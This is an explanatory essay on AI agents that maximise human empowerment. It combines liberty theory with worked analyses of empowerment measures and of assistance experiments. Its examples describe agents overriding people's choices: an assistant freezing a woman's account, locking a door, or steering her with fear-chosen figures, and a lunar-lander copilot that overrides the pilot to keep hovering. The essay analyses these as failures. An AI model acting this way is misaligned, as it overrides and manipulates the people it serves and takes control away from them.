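# AI agents that maximise human empowerment or capabilities, and what they may do to human choices

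## Freedom from interference and freedom as real opportunity

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. One way to make such an agent helpful is to have it work out what people want and bring that about. A capability-maximising agent instead tries to maximise some measure of human empowerment, power or capability, so that people can do more of whatever they turn out to want.

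An agent that aims to expand what people can do is appealing because it doesn't need to know their goals in advance. But people regularly use their freedom in ways that leave them with less of it, such as by taking vows, signing twenty-year contracts, smoking, or putting their savings into a relative's risky business. The agent seems to have a reason to interfere with these choices. Whether that reason is a good one depends partly on what freedom is, which philosophers were debating long before anyone proposed building such agents.

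### Berlin's distinction and MacCallum's reply

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1959) distinguished two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is how much room others leave a person to act as he is able, and the second is who or what controls what he does. Negative liberty concerns the first question and means the absence of interference by other agents with what one might do. Positive liberty concerns the second and means being one's own master.

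The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. She turns left at one junction and right at the next, with no roadblocks and nobody forcing her either way, so she is free in the negative sense. But she is addicted to cigarettes and is rushing to the tobacconist before it closes, though she knows the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She is unfree in the positive sense because she is controlled by a craving she would rather not have.

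Negative liberty is narrower than the everyday meaning of "freedom". Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air, or cannot read because he is blind, is not being coerced, and Berlin wrote that "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom." Poverty is a harder case. Berlin thought a man too poor to buy a loaf of bread that he may legally buy is unfree only if we also accept a theory that other people's arrangements keep him poor.

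The phrase "might do" in the definition also covers things people don't want to do. If freedom meant that nobody stops people from doing what they want, they could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Defenders of negative liberty therefore count the options open to a person, whether or not the person wants to take them. An assistant that only had to satisfy people's desires could succeed by reducing those desires, but this would not help an assistant that had to preserve negative liberty.

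Berlin's worry about positive liberty was political. Once people divide the self into a higher, rational part and a lower, impulsive one, somebody can claim to speak for the higher part and coerce the whole person in the name of his own freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing me for a good I am too blind to see may sometimes benefit me, and wrote that "indeed it may enlarge the scope of my liberty". But he rejected the claim that, because the result is good for me, I have really willed it and so have not been coerced. His concession is close to the argument for letting a capability-maximising agent stop a person today so that she can do more tomorrow. On Berlin's account, the agent has coerced her even though her liberty may well be larger afterwards.

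The American legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) that dividing freedom into two concepts is a mistake. He held that every intelligible claim about freedom has the same three-part form: *x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*, where *x* is an agent, *y* an obstacle and *z* an action or condition. Everyday speech often leaves out one of these parts. "Smith is free to leave the country" mentions no obstacle, but the speaker probably means that no law stops Smith, even if he lacks the fare or has promised somebody to stay. On this view, "freedom from" and "freedom to" are two parts of one claim, and people who seem to disagree about what freedom is disagree about what *x*, *y* and *z* should be. In the driver's case, one side takes the agent to be the whole woman, including her cravings, and looks for obstacles outside her. The other takes the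 agent to be her reflective self and counts the craving as an obstacle.

MacCallum describes all freedom with a single formula, in which someone is free from some obstacle to do something. Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* calls this one of the most widely accepted claims in the theory of liberty. Berlin would not have accepted it, because he held that supporters of negative and positive liberty have irreconcilable attitudes to the ends of life, and a shared formula does not resolve that disagreement. MacCallum's formula is still more useful than Berlin's distinction for comparing designs of AI agents, since anyone who tells a machine to increase human freedom has to specify whose freedom, which obstacles count, and which actions people should be free to perform.

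The middle blank causes the most disagreement. If a neighbour locks me in my house, I am both unable and unfree to leave. If a snowdrift blocks the door, most defenders of negative liberty say that I am merely unable to leave. If the neighbour then stands outside with a shovel and does nothing, some theorists hold that his omission makes me unfree, at least where he could easily clear the snow, and others deny it. An AI assistant will often be in the neighbour's position, able to remove an obstacle it did not create.

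### Functionings and capabilities

Some philosophers reject the distinction between being unfree and being unable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defences of the capability approach rely on rejecting it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed that approach to judge how well people's lives are going. In it, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as taking part in politics or being nourished. A capability is a functioning that a person has a real opportunity to achieve, whether or not she chooses it.

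In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) explains the difference with an example from Sen. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same nutritional functioning, but their capabilities differ because only the person fasting is able to eat. A measure of only what people eat would give both the same score.

A person can also be free from interference and still lack the capability to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She cannot vote, although her negative liberty to vote is intact unless somebody put the station out of her reach. A woman who lived next door to a polling station in a society that bars women from voting would also lack the capability, but because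 of interference.

Berlin took such cases seriously. He wrote that offering political rights to people who are underfed, illiterate and diseased mocks their condition, and that they may need medicine before they need liberty. He still insisted that medicine and liberty are different goods, and that a person who gives up some of one to get the other has lost something. The distinction changes what an AI agent has to do, even if it can look like a quarrel over a word among philosophers. An agent that has to raise the capabilities of the woman without a car must find her a lift, whereas an agent that only has to avoid interfering with her can do nothing.

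Giving people resources does not guarantee them real opportunities either, because what they can do with a resource depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which the literature calls conversion factors. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) give the example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands but may do nothing for her in a desert. They argue that anyone assessing an AI tool should look at these conditions first, so the number of tools an assistant has given someone is a poor measure of her capabilities.

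Even for Sen, freedom involves more than opportunities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* he imagines that somebody forces a woman named Natasha to go out for the evening when she would have chosen to go out anyway. She does what she wanted to do, but her freedom has still been violated. Sen calls this a loss in the process aspect of freedom, which he distinguishes from the opportunity aspect. He adds that the opportunity aspect may suffer too, because a plausible account of a person's opportunities can include having options and choosing freely among them. This distinction is a problem for any agent that counts what people can achieve. Forcing Natasha to go out is wrong even if the agent correctly predicted her choice, and an agent that considers only where she ends up would overlook that wrong.

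### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. It is soft if the choice is uninformed or involuntary, and hard if the choice is informed and voluntary. Taking a glass from someone who does not know that it contains antifreeze is soft paternalism. Taking a glass of whisky from a sober adult who knows its effects is hard paternalism. Stopping a drunk person from driving because he may kill a pedestrian is not paternalism, because the purpose is to protect someone else.

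Some cases are hard to classify. Stopping a smoker who is driving to buy cigarettes is soft paternalism if addiction makes her choice involuntary and hard paternalism if it doesn't, and she might herself disagree from one day to the next about which it is. An agent whose designers allow it only soft paternalism therefore needs a test of voluntariness. A loose enough test would class almost every choice that looks foolish as involuntary.

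Nussbaum mostly opposes paternalism, arguing that governments should promote capabilities and leave functionings to the individual. She writes that a policy that promotes health is morally very different from one that promotes the capability to be healthy, because only the second respects people's choices about how to live. The philosopher Richard Arneson, by contrast, has defended using government power to make people adopt healthy habits. Nussbaum does allow exceptions. She holds that children must attend school, because adult capabilities depend on it, and that a government may not let citizens trade away respectful treatment.

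She also says people can reasonably disagree about the right to do things that would seem to destroy some or all of a person's capabilities, such as taking hard drugs, selling organs or playing very risky sports. Respect for choice protects someone who fasts for a week and could eat at any time, but it gives much less guidance when a fast will leave someone unable to choose anything. Respecting the capability that person is exercising now then conflicts with preserving their capabilities for later, and a capability-maximising agent has to put a weight on each.

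### Objective, policy and state

Three technical terms describe how such an agent works. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, including every detail that affects what can happen next. The agent usually observes only part of it. The *policy* is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The *objective* is the quantity the designers want the agent to make large. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the policy so that the agent scores higher on the objective. The trained agent may fall short of the best possible score, or may reach a high score in a way nobody intended.

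Suppose an assistant manages a woman's accounts, and she decides to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. The state includes her balance, the pending payment and the restaurant's real prospects, which the assistant can only estimate. The objective is the number of projects she can afford, added up over this year and next. To use invented figures, if the assistant makes the payment, she can afford ten projects this year, including the restaurant, and an average of four next year, because restaurants often fail. The total is 14. If the assistant freezes the account, she can afford nine this year and ten next year, a total of 19, so an assistant that maximises this objective freezes the account.

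A rule that limits action, such as "Never freeze her account against her instructions", removes one action from the assistant's options, however high that action would have scored, and the assistant chooses among the rest. Under a maximised objective, by contrast, a large enough gain next year justifies any restriction this year. An agent can also comply with the rule by doing nothing, whereas a maximising agent always has a reason to do more if that would raise the total. The rule also applies only to the agent's own conduct. Telling an agent to minimise interference from all sources would give it another objective, and it might then block one person to stop her from blocking two others.

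Designers can combine the two by giving an agent an objective to maximise within rules. The agent then pursues the objective through whatever actions the rules allow. Suppose a stern warning would persuade the woman to invest less, so that she has ten projects this year and an average of six next year. The total is 16, compared with 14 if the assistant simply obeys her. If the rules forbid freezing, the assistant's best remaining action is to persuade her to invest less.

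### Six responses to a decision

An agent can do more than obey or forbid a decision it would not make itself. The restaurant case allows six options.

| Response | What the assistant does | What the woman can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help | Declines to make the payment | Make it herself, or ask someone else |
| Delay | Makes the payment three days late | Wait, or change her mind |
| Withhold the means | Keeps back a password or tool that she needs | Look for another route |
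| Block | Freezes the account so that no payment gets through | Nothing that would carry out the decision |
| Reverse | Recalls the money after she has sent it | Nothing that would make the payment stick |
| Steer | Offers facts or arguments meant to change her mind | Everything she could do before |

Only blocking and reversing count here as overriding, because only they make her decision ineffective. The other four may still be wrong, and some can do more harm than a brief block. The boundaries also depend on circumstances. A delay that lasts past the friend's deadline makes the decision ineffective, so it amounts to a block. If an assistant withholds the only password, she is little better off than if her account were frozen. Whether the assistant has made her unfree is the same dispute as the one about the neighbour and the snowdrift. As one assistant handles more of a person's affairs,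 its refusals differ less in practice from its blocks.

Steering is the hardest to classify. It removes no options, so simply counting the available options doesn't detect it. But other people can also create obstacles inside a person's mind, as in brainwashing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on whether a person formed her desires by reflecting on her options or through pressure, manipulation or ignorance. An accurate figure for how often restaurants fail helps her to reflect. A figure that the assistant picked because it would frighten her may be just as accurate, but it influences her through fear.

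Here, an objective permits a response if an agent maximising it would score highest in some situation by responding that way. This can be calculated, and the result can differ between two objectives that are both called empowerment. A justification is a reason for treating this woman in this way that still holds when she objects. For each objective that researchers have proposed, we therefore need to ask which of the six responses it permits and whether that permission amounts to a justification.

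## Empowerment as a measure of control over the future

Artificial life researchers developed the oldest of these objectives to motivate agents that have no task, not to guide assistants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, observed that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. Sugar, status and money have little in common except that each gives whoever has it more possibilities. Players of the board game Othello had already found a similar rule, to prefer positions that leave them more moves.

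Counting an agent's available actions would be a crude way to measure its control over the future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), give the example of an agent that can perform a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result, and so has no control over its world. One action can also have different results on different occasions. They handled both problems with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines.

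### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose a sender transmits a signal X, and a receiver gets a signal Y that noise may have altered. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount that Y reveals about X on average. Its unit is the bit, which is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

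Here p(x) is how often the sender transmits x, p(y|x) is the chance that x arrives as y, and p(y) is how often y arrives overall. The sum runs over all pairs of x and y. Each term's logarithm compares p(y|x) with p(y). If the two are always equal, every logarithm is zero and the received signal carries no information about what was sent.

Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal, as well as on the line. Someone who always sends the same signal conveys no information, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(x) can achieve, so it depends only on the line.

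Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its world. The world plays the part of the line. The sent signal is a sequence of n actions, and the received signal is the state n steps later:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The agent starts in state s, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. In the original version, the received signal is what the agent's sensors register, so influence the agent can never perceive doesn't count. Later versions often use the state itself or part of it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, uses a filter to select which components of the future state matter.

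The maximum measures how much an agent could affect the world and does not predict what anyone will do. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that an agent seeking empowerment works out the effects it could have without carrying them all out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise describes the maximising behaviour as a way to score a state.

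### Doors

Each morning, a woman in a corridor has to go through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. The relevant state is the room she ends up in. If she used each door a quarter of the time, anyone who found her in a room would learn which of four equally likely doors she had chosen. That is as much information as the answers to two yes-or-no questions, or 2 bits. No other way of distributing her choices would give more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit.

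When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about, so doubling the outcomes adds one bit. The figure therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a person is in a corridor with four doors, each leading to a different room. If only entering a room counts as an outcome, her empowerment is 2 bits with all the doors open and 1 bit with two locked. If staying in the corridor also counts, the figures are 2.32 bits and 1.58 bits.

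A small chance of error can greatly reduce empowerment. Suppose a person chooses between two doors, and whichever she chooses, she has a 10% chance of ending up behind the other one. If she uses the doors equally often, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about her choice before we see where she ended up. Once we see, we are 90% sure which door she chose, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, which is little more than half of the 1 bit she would have if the doors were reliable. If the error rate rose to 50%, she would have no empowerment at all, although she could still choose either door.

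A duplicate door, by contrast, adds no empowerment. Suppose two of three doors lead to the same room. Using each door a third of the time gives only 0.92 bits, but using the door to the separate room half the time gives 1 bit. Empowerment is defined as the maximum, so it is 1 bit, the same as with two doors to different rooms.

A locked door costs her the same number of bits whether a neighbour turned the key or the lock rusted, so empowerment differs greatly from negative liberty. When MacCallum's formula is applied to empowerment, the obstacle can be anything that makes the results of her actions fewer or less reliable, and what she is free to do can be anything that produces a distinguishable state. Being able to enter a broom cupboard therefore counts for as much as being able to enter a library.

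### The horizon

Empowerment can change a great deal with the horizon, which is the number of steps, n. On an endless grid where an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step, it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 2n² + 2n + 1 in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. Klyubin and colleagues also measured every cell of a maze with 100 cells. At one step, the cells scored between 1 and 2.32 bits. At ten steps, they scored between 4.50 and 6.41 bits, so the agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst position and 85 from the best.

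A longer horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each of the corridor's four doors opens into a room with no other exit, while a house has a single door that opens onto a square where sixteen streets meet. If the woman has to keep moving where she can, the corridor gives her 2 bits at one step and the house gives her none. At two steps, the corridor still gives her 2 bits, but the house gives her 4. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing for the next hour but may be able to do much more next year because of the operation. The definition lets the designer choose the horizon, and nothing that happens after step n counts.

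Designers also have to decide whether the person may react to events as they happen. In the original version, she fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and only the last state counts. Suppose a taxi drops her at random on the north or south side of a station. Turning left leads to the town from one side and to the sea from the other, and turning right does the reverse. If she has to choose her turn before the journey, she can't influence where she ends up, so she scores 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what has happened so far and count the whole path, which gives her 1 bit. Their version is more generous and probably closer to what people mean by control.

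### What an assistant would do about a bad door

In the restaurant case, the assistant gave this year and next year equal weight. Designers usually apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a result once for each step of delay. That number partly determines whether an assistant that maximises empowerment blocks a decision that closes off options.

Suppose one of the four doors leads to a room that nobody can leave, and the woman is about to go through it. From any of the other three rooms, she will be back in the corridor by morning. The assistant maximises her one-step empowerment today plus tomorrow's multiplied by a discount factor γ. If it does nothing, she has 2 bits today and none tomorrow, for a total of 2. If it locks the door for good, she has three doors, or about 1.58 bits, on both days, for a total of 1.58 + 1.58γ. Locking the door gives the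 higher total whenever γ is above about 0.26, so even an assistant that discounts tomorrow heavily would lock it.

Suppose a warning would persuade her to stay out. She would then have all four doors on both days, for a total of 2 + 2γ, which is always more than the assistant gets by locking one. Under this objective, the assistant therefore steers her if it can and otherwise blocks her. The calculation doesn't include her reasons, so it is the same whether the room is a trap she hasn't noticed or a convent she has decided to enter for life.

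### Effective empowerment and the resolute person

Calculating a maximum over everything a person might do is impractical outside small worlds, and an assistant normally sees only what people actually do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry into future states given how it actually behaves. The paper measures how much information the person's current action gives about the state a random number of steps later, with near steps likelier than distant ones, and adds this up over time with a discount factor. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with a fixed horizon. Neither version takes a maximum over possible behaviour, so both depend on the person's habits.

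The difference is large for people who know what they want. This is how both measures score the woman in the corridor, if one door is blue and every door works reliably:

| Doors and behaviour | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Four open, uses each equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four open, takes the blue door nine times in ten and the others equally often | 2 bits | 0.63 bits |
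| Four open, always takes the blue door | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Only the blue door open | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A person who always takes the same door has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, even if all four doors are open to her. Her choice is certain in advance, so finding her behind the blue door reveals nothing new about it. She scores the same as someone with only one door, and less than someone who picks doors by rolling a die. An assistant that maximised her effective empowerment could lock the three doors she never uses without lowering her score. If it could influence her habits, it could raise her score by making her choice less predictable.

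Sen distinguished fasting from starving, but effective empowerment does not capture this difference when the person fasting is determined enough. Yang and colleagues illustrate the measure with two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. They expect that agent to score higher even if it doesn't choose to leave, but under their formula it does so only if there is some chance that it will use the key.

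How people really behave still matters, because the maximum counts options that they have no way of finding. Suppose a safe opens with a six-digit code that the woman doesn't know. She could in principle enter the right code or a wrong one, so her empowerment over the safe is 1 bit. If she tries one code at random, her effective empowerment is about 0.00002 bits, which describes her position much better. Empowerment can therefore overstate what people can do when they lack knowledge, while effective empowerment can understate how free someone is who has already decided what to do.

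### Averaging over possible goals

The resolute woman's score rises if the calculation covers the different goals she might have had. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want the library, the kitchen, the garden or the workshop. She will go straight to the right door, so her actions are completely predictable once we know her goal, but across the four possible goals they still carry 2 bits of information. Locking the garden door would then lower her score, because she might have wanted the garden.

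Ruiz-Serra and colleagues develop this idea as goal revelation, the information that a person's path through the world gives an observer about her goal. They prove that it can't exceed the information her actions carry into that path, which can't exceed her empowerment. They also identify a serious weakness, which is that goal revelation doesn't measure whether she reaches her goal. If someone rewired the corridor so that every door led to the wrong room, the woman who wanted the garden might always end up in the kitchen. An observer who knew about the rewiring could still infer everyone's goal, so the score would stay at 2 bits although nobody got what she wanted. Goal-based power avoids this problem because it measures how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably.

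Myers and colleagues use the same averaging to connect effective empowerment with what people want. They assume that the human has some goal, which the assistant doesn't know, and chooses actions that serve it more often than actions that don't. A number β describes how consistently she does so. For discount factors close enough to 1, they prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where E is effective empowerment, J is how well people do by their own goals on average, and e is the constant 2.718. If people have a lot of effective empowerment, in other words, they can't on average be doing very badly. The guarantee gets weaker as β rises, so for a given amount of effective empowerment it offers the least to the most consistent people.

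The proof also needs two assumptions that often fail in real life. One is that goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so that nobody is more likely to want a warm house than a cold one. The other is that a person can reach any state given unlimited time, so her position today doesn't affect where she ends up in the long run. This excludes irreversible decisions, where an assistant that protects future options has the most reason to intervene. An average can also hide a bad result for one person. Myers and colleagues themselves warn that the objective may conflict with a goal that limits other goals, and give the example of having a child, which narrows a family's choice of holidays.

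### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed human empowerment as part of a general guide for robots that live and work among people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that follow three ranked laws: they must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, they must obey human orders, and they must protect their own existence. Salge and Polani agree with the spirit of these laws but doubt that engineers can give them to a machine as sentences. Robots perceive the world so differently from people that it is hard to connect a word like "harm" to anything their sensors register. The rule would be ambiguous even to a robot with perfect English, since lawyers regularly argue about what counts as harm. An off switch doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that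 stops in the middle of a vital task may hurt someone.

Salge and Polani propose using empowerment to guide robots, which can compute it from a short-term model of how actions change what follows. A broken robot can't affect anything, so preserving its own empowerment gives a robot a reason to avoid damage. A dead person has no empowerment and an injured one usually has less, so preserving a person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect her. A robot that only minimised the risk of harm might keep her indoors for good, but that would reduce her empowerment, so a robot that preserved it would have a reason not to. Salge and Polani also hope to use empowerment to describe how the robot responds to her actions. As some evidence that people care about empowerment, they cite an experiment by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment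 with frustration and performed better when they had more.

Salge and Polani call empowerment a heuristic, not a complete account of ethical behaviour, and treat safety and obedience as secondary to the robot's main job. Their proposal avoids defining harm in words, but designers face the same difficulty when they choose the states and the horizon. With a horizon of an hour, the robot would have to stop the surgeon from giving the anaesthetic. Pain that leaves a person as able as before does not reduce her empowerment, although most people would call it harm. Asimov ranked his laws, but anyone who replaces them with several empowerment measures still has to decide how much of the robot's empowerment to give up for the human's.

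### The convergence argument

Some writers on AI safety claim that an AI could serve human values without knowing what they are. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means. If one woman hopes to sail round the world in twenty years and another hopes to found a school, both should spend the next fifteen years staying healthy, saving money, learning things and making useful friends. The further ahead they plan, the more of their best plan consists of steps like these, which depend little on the goal. Empowerment is roughly a measure of these shared means, so an AI that empowers both women helps each towards her goal without its designers having to specify either one. Advocates add that people's values may change over the centuries, so fixing today's values in a powerful machine would be dangerous, whereas the means would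 stay useful.

For the first step, Yang and colleagues cite mathematical results by Turner and Tadepalli which suggest that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. But "most" here means most of the goals that one could write down, and human goals are not a random sample of those. The theorem of Myers and colleagues has the same gap, because it assumes that goals are spread evenly over every state.

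A more direct objection is that people also care about the near term. The convergence is complete only for someone with a discount factor of 1, who gives distant results as much weight as immediate ones. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a result twenty years away keeps 82% of its weight. With a factor of 0.8, it keeps about 1%. Suppose a woman whose factor is 0.8 wants to spend her savings on a trip with her father while he can still travel. An assistant that maximises her options twenty years from now will favour keeping the money, because it gives the distant future more weight than she does. If it always looks twenty years ahead, it will favour keeping the money again every year. Means are valuable because people eventually use them up on something, and the objective includes no point at which they should.

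Defenders reply that an AI can easily learn near-term wishes from what people ask for and how they react, and use empowerment only for the distant future. That is reasonable, but it abandons much of the original claim. The designers now need a model of what people want after all, and a rule for how much control over the future a person may give up for what they want now. Whether the woman can take the trip depends on that rule, and the convergence argument doesn't supply it.

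People also care about others. Someone who gives half her income to her sister has fewer options afterwards, however long the horizon. A parent may want her grown children to be able to ignore her. An assistant that maximised such a person's own empowerment would have a reason to discourage her generosity, even though she values it. Defenders answer that the assistant should empower everyone, so that money she gives away still counts when her sister has it. The assistant could then help with the gift if it raised the sister's options at least as much as it lowered hers. But the total would be the same if the assistant moved the money without asking her. The designers would also have to choose how much weight each person gets. Convergence makes that choice harder, since people who all want the same means will often want the same money, jobs and land.

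## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment

Researchers have built several assistants on this idea, and each time they replaced empowerment with something easier to compute. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", described what they believed was the first such assistant to help real people. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more reward. The reward had two parts:

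R = R₀ + c × E

Here R₀ covers whatever the designers want regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is a weight of zero or more that sets how much R₀ the assistant will give up for one more unit of E.

### Moving blocks

In the first test, a simulated person tried to reach a goal on a grid, but blocks too heavy for her to move trapped her in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could push the blocks and was given her position but not her goal. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from her movements, running 100 trials of each. The table gives the share of trials in which she reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

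| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Guesses among all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises her empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Guessing was faster when the guess was right. When it was wrong, the assistant pushed a block onto the cell she wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, until the trial ended at 1,000 steps. The empowering assistant did not rely on a guess, but it was slower because it cleared space in general, including space she had no use for.

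### The lunar lander

Du and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program shared the controls. It was not given the flags' location, but it had a record of the player's last 20 commands and was rewarded for landing in the right place. It estimated how much reward would follow each of the six possible commands. If the estimate for the player's command was below the highest estimate by more than a set margin, the program substituted another command. Otherwise, it let the player's command through.

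Du and colleagues used a proxy for empowerment because calculating it exactly would have been too slow for a copilot that learns while somebody plays. The computer simulated ten random sequences of commands from the lander's current state. The score was the variance of the lander's final positions, which measures how spread out they were. A craft that is falling fast hits the ground in much the same place whatever the thrusters do, so it scores lower than a slow, upright one. The proxy is only reliable if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. Otherwise, a gusty patch of sky would score high even if the player had little control there.

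In a first round with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. A pilot that chose the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that also earned the empowerment bonus. A pilot with slow reactions landed about as often with the bonus (37.3%) as without it (38.4%).

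Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Half started with one copilot and half with the other. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowering one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control higher with it too, at 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, players said the empowering copilot made the lander steadier but weakened their control over the side thrusters.

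### Why the copilot hovered

The good results came from a small weight, c, on empowerment. As c rose, the copilot did more to keep the lander stable, and when c was too high it tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues attribute this to the copilot prioritising stability too much. They don't report the weight at which the hovering began, or how often anyone managed to land with such a copilot.

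While the lander is high up, ten random sequences of commands end with it in widely spread positions, so the copilot gets a large bonus at every step. Near the ground, the sequences end closer together and the bonus shrinks. The bonus stops once the lander comes to rest, because the game is over and the player can't influence anything. The copilot keeps getting the bonus while the lander is in the air but gets the reward for landing only once.

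Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and the variance in flight averages 20. Landing takes 300 steps, and the game ends after 1,000. With c at 0.001, the copilot earns a bonus of 0.02 points per step, so landing brings 106 points and hovering until time runs out brings −80. With c at 0.1, the bonus is 2 points per step, so landing brings 700 points and hovering brings 1,900. The copilot scores more by hovering when c is above about 0.014.

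The margin meant to protect the player's control helps little, because the copilot measures it in the same points. With c at 0.1, a command that commits the lander to coming down scores 1,200 points lower than staying up, so the copilot will override the command unless the margin is enormous.

Part of this failure comes from the proxy. The computer calculates the bonus from random commands, so the bonus does not depend on whether the player's own commands get through. A copilot that ignored her entirely would still collect the full bonus for keeping the craft in a position from which somebody could have gone anywhere. Her real empowerment would then be 0 bits, because it measures how much her actions can affect the results once the copilot's behaviour is taken into account.

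Even a correct measure of empowerment would not get the player to the ground. A copilot that maximised it would let her fly left, right and up, and would have a reason to refuse the one command that ends the flight. Her whole purpose is to land, but the objective counts landing only as a loss of options. The assistant in the corridor locked the door to the room with no exit for the same reason.

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the weight with which pilots landed most often. They could do this because they knew that pilots wanted to land, and they had also put the landing reward into R₀. Their study is good evidence that a little empowerment improves an assistant whose designers already know the task, but much weaker evidence that it improves one built without any knowledge of what people want. The designers of that assistant couldn't use the method to tell which weight was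 too high.

### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper without the simulator that the lander copilot needed. The helper learns by watching another agent, the leader. The simplest of their three measures counts the states that the leader could reach within n steps. The second uses the entropy, or uncertainty, of the leader's position n steps later. The third, which takes the least computation, uses only the uncertainty of the leader's next move. All the leaders in their experiments were computer programs.

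In one grid world, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. In another grid world, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. When it looked only a short way ahead but gave later steps a lot of weight, it blocked the entrance to the passage.

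The helper did this because a leader in a narrow passage has few neighbouring cells to move to. Staying in the open raised the score but kept the leader from the apple. A longer horizon solved the problem. At 12 steps, the leader could get from any cell on this small grid to any other, so entering the passage no longer reduced its options, but blocking the passage did. This works only if the leader can come back out. It would not help the lander's pilot, because a finished game does not restart, however long the horizon.

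Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method on the same two grids at every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 gave the right behaviour in both grids. Franzmeyer's group suspects that the proxy mixes the helper's own influence with the leader's. In either case, someone who didn't know where the apple was could not have told which horizon was right.

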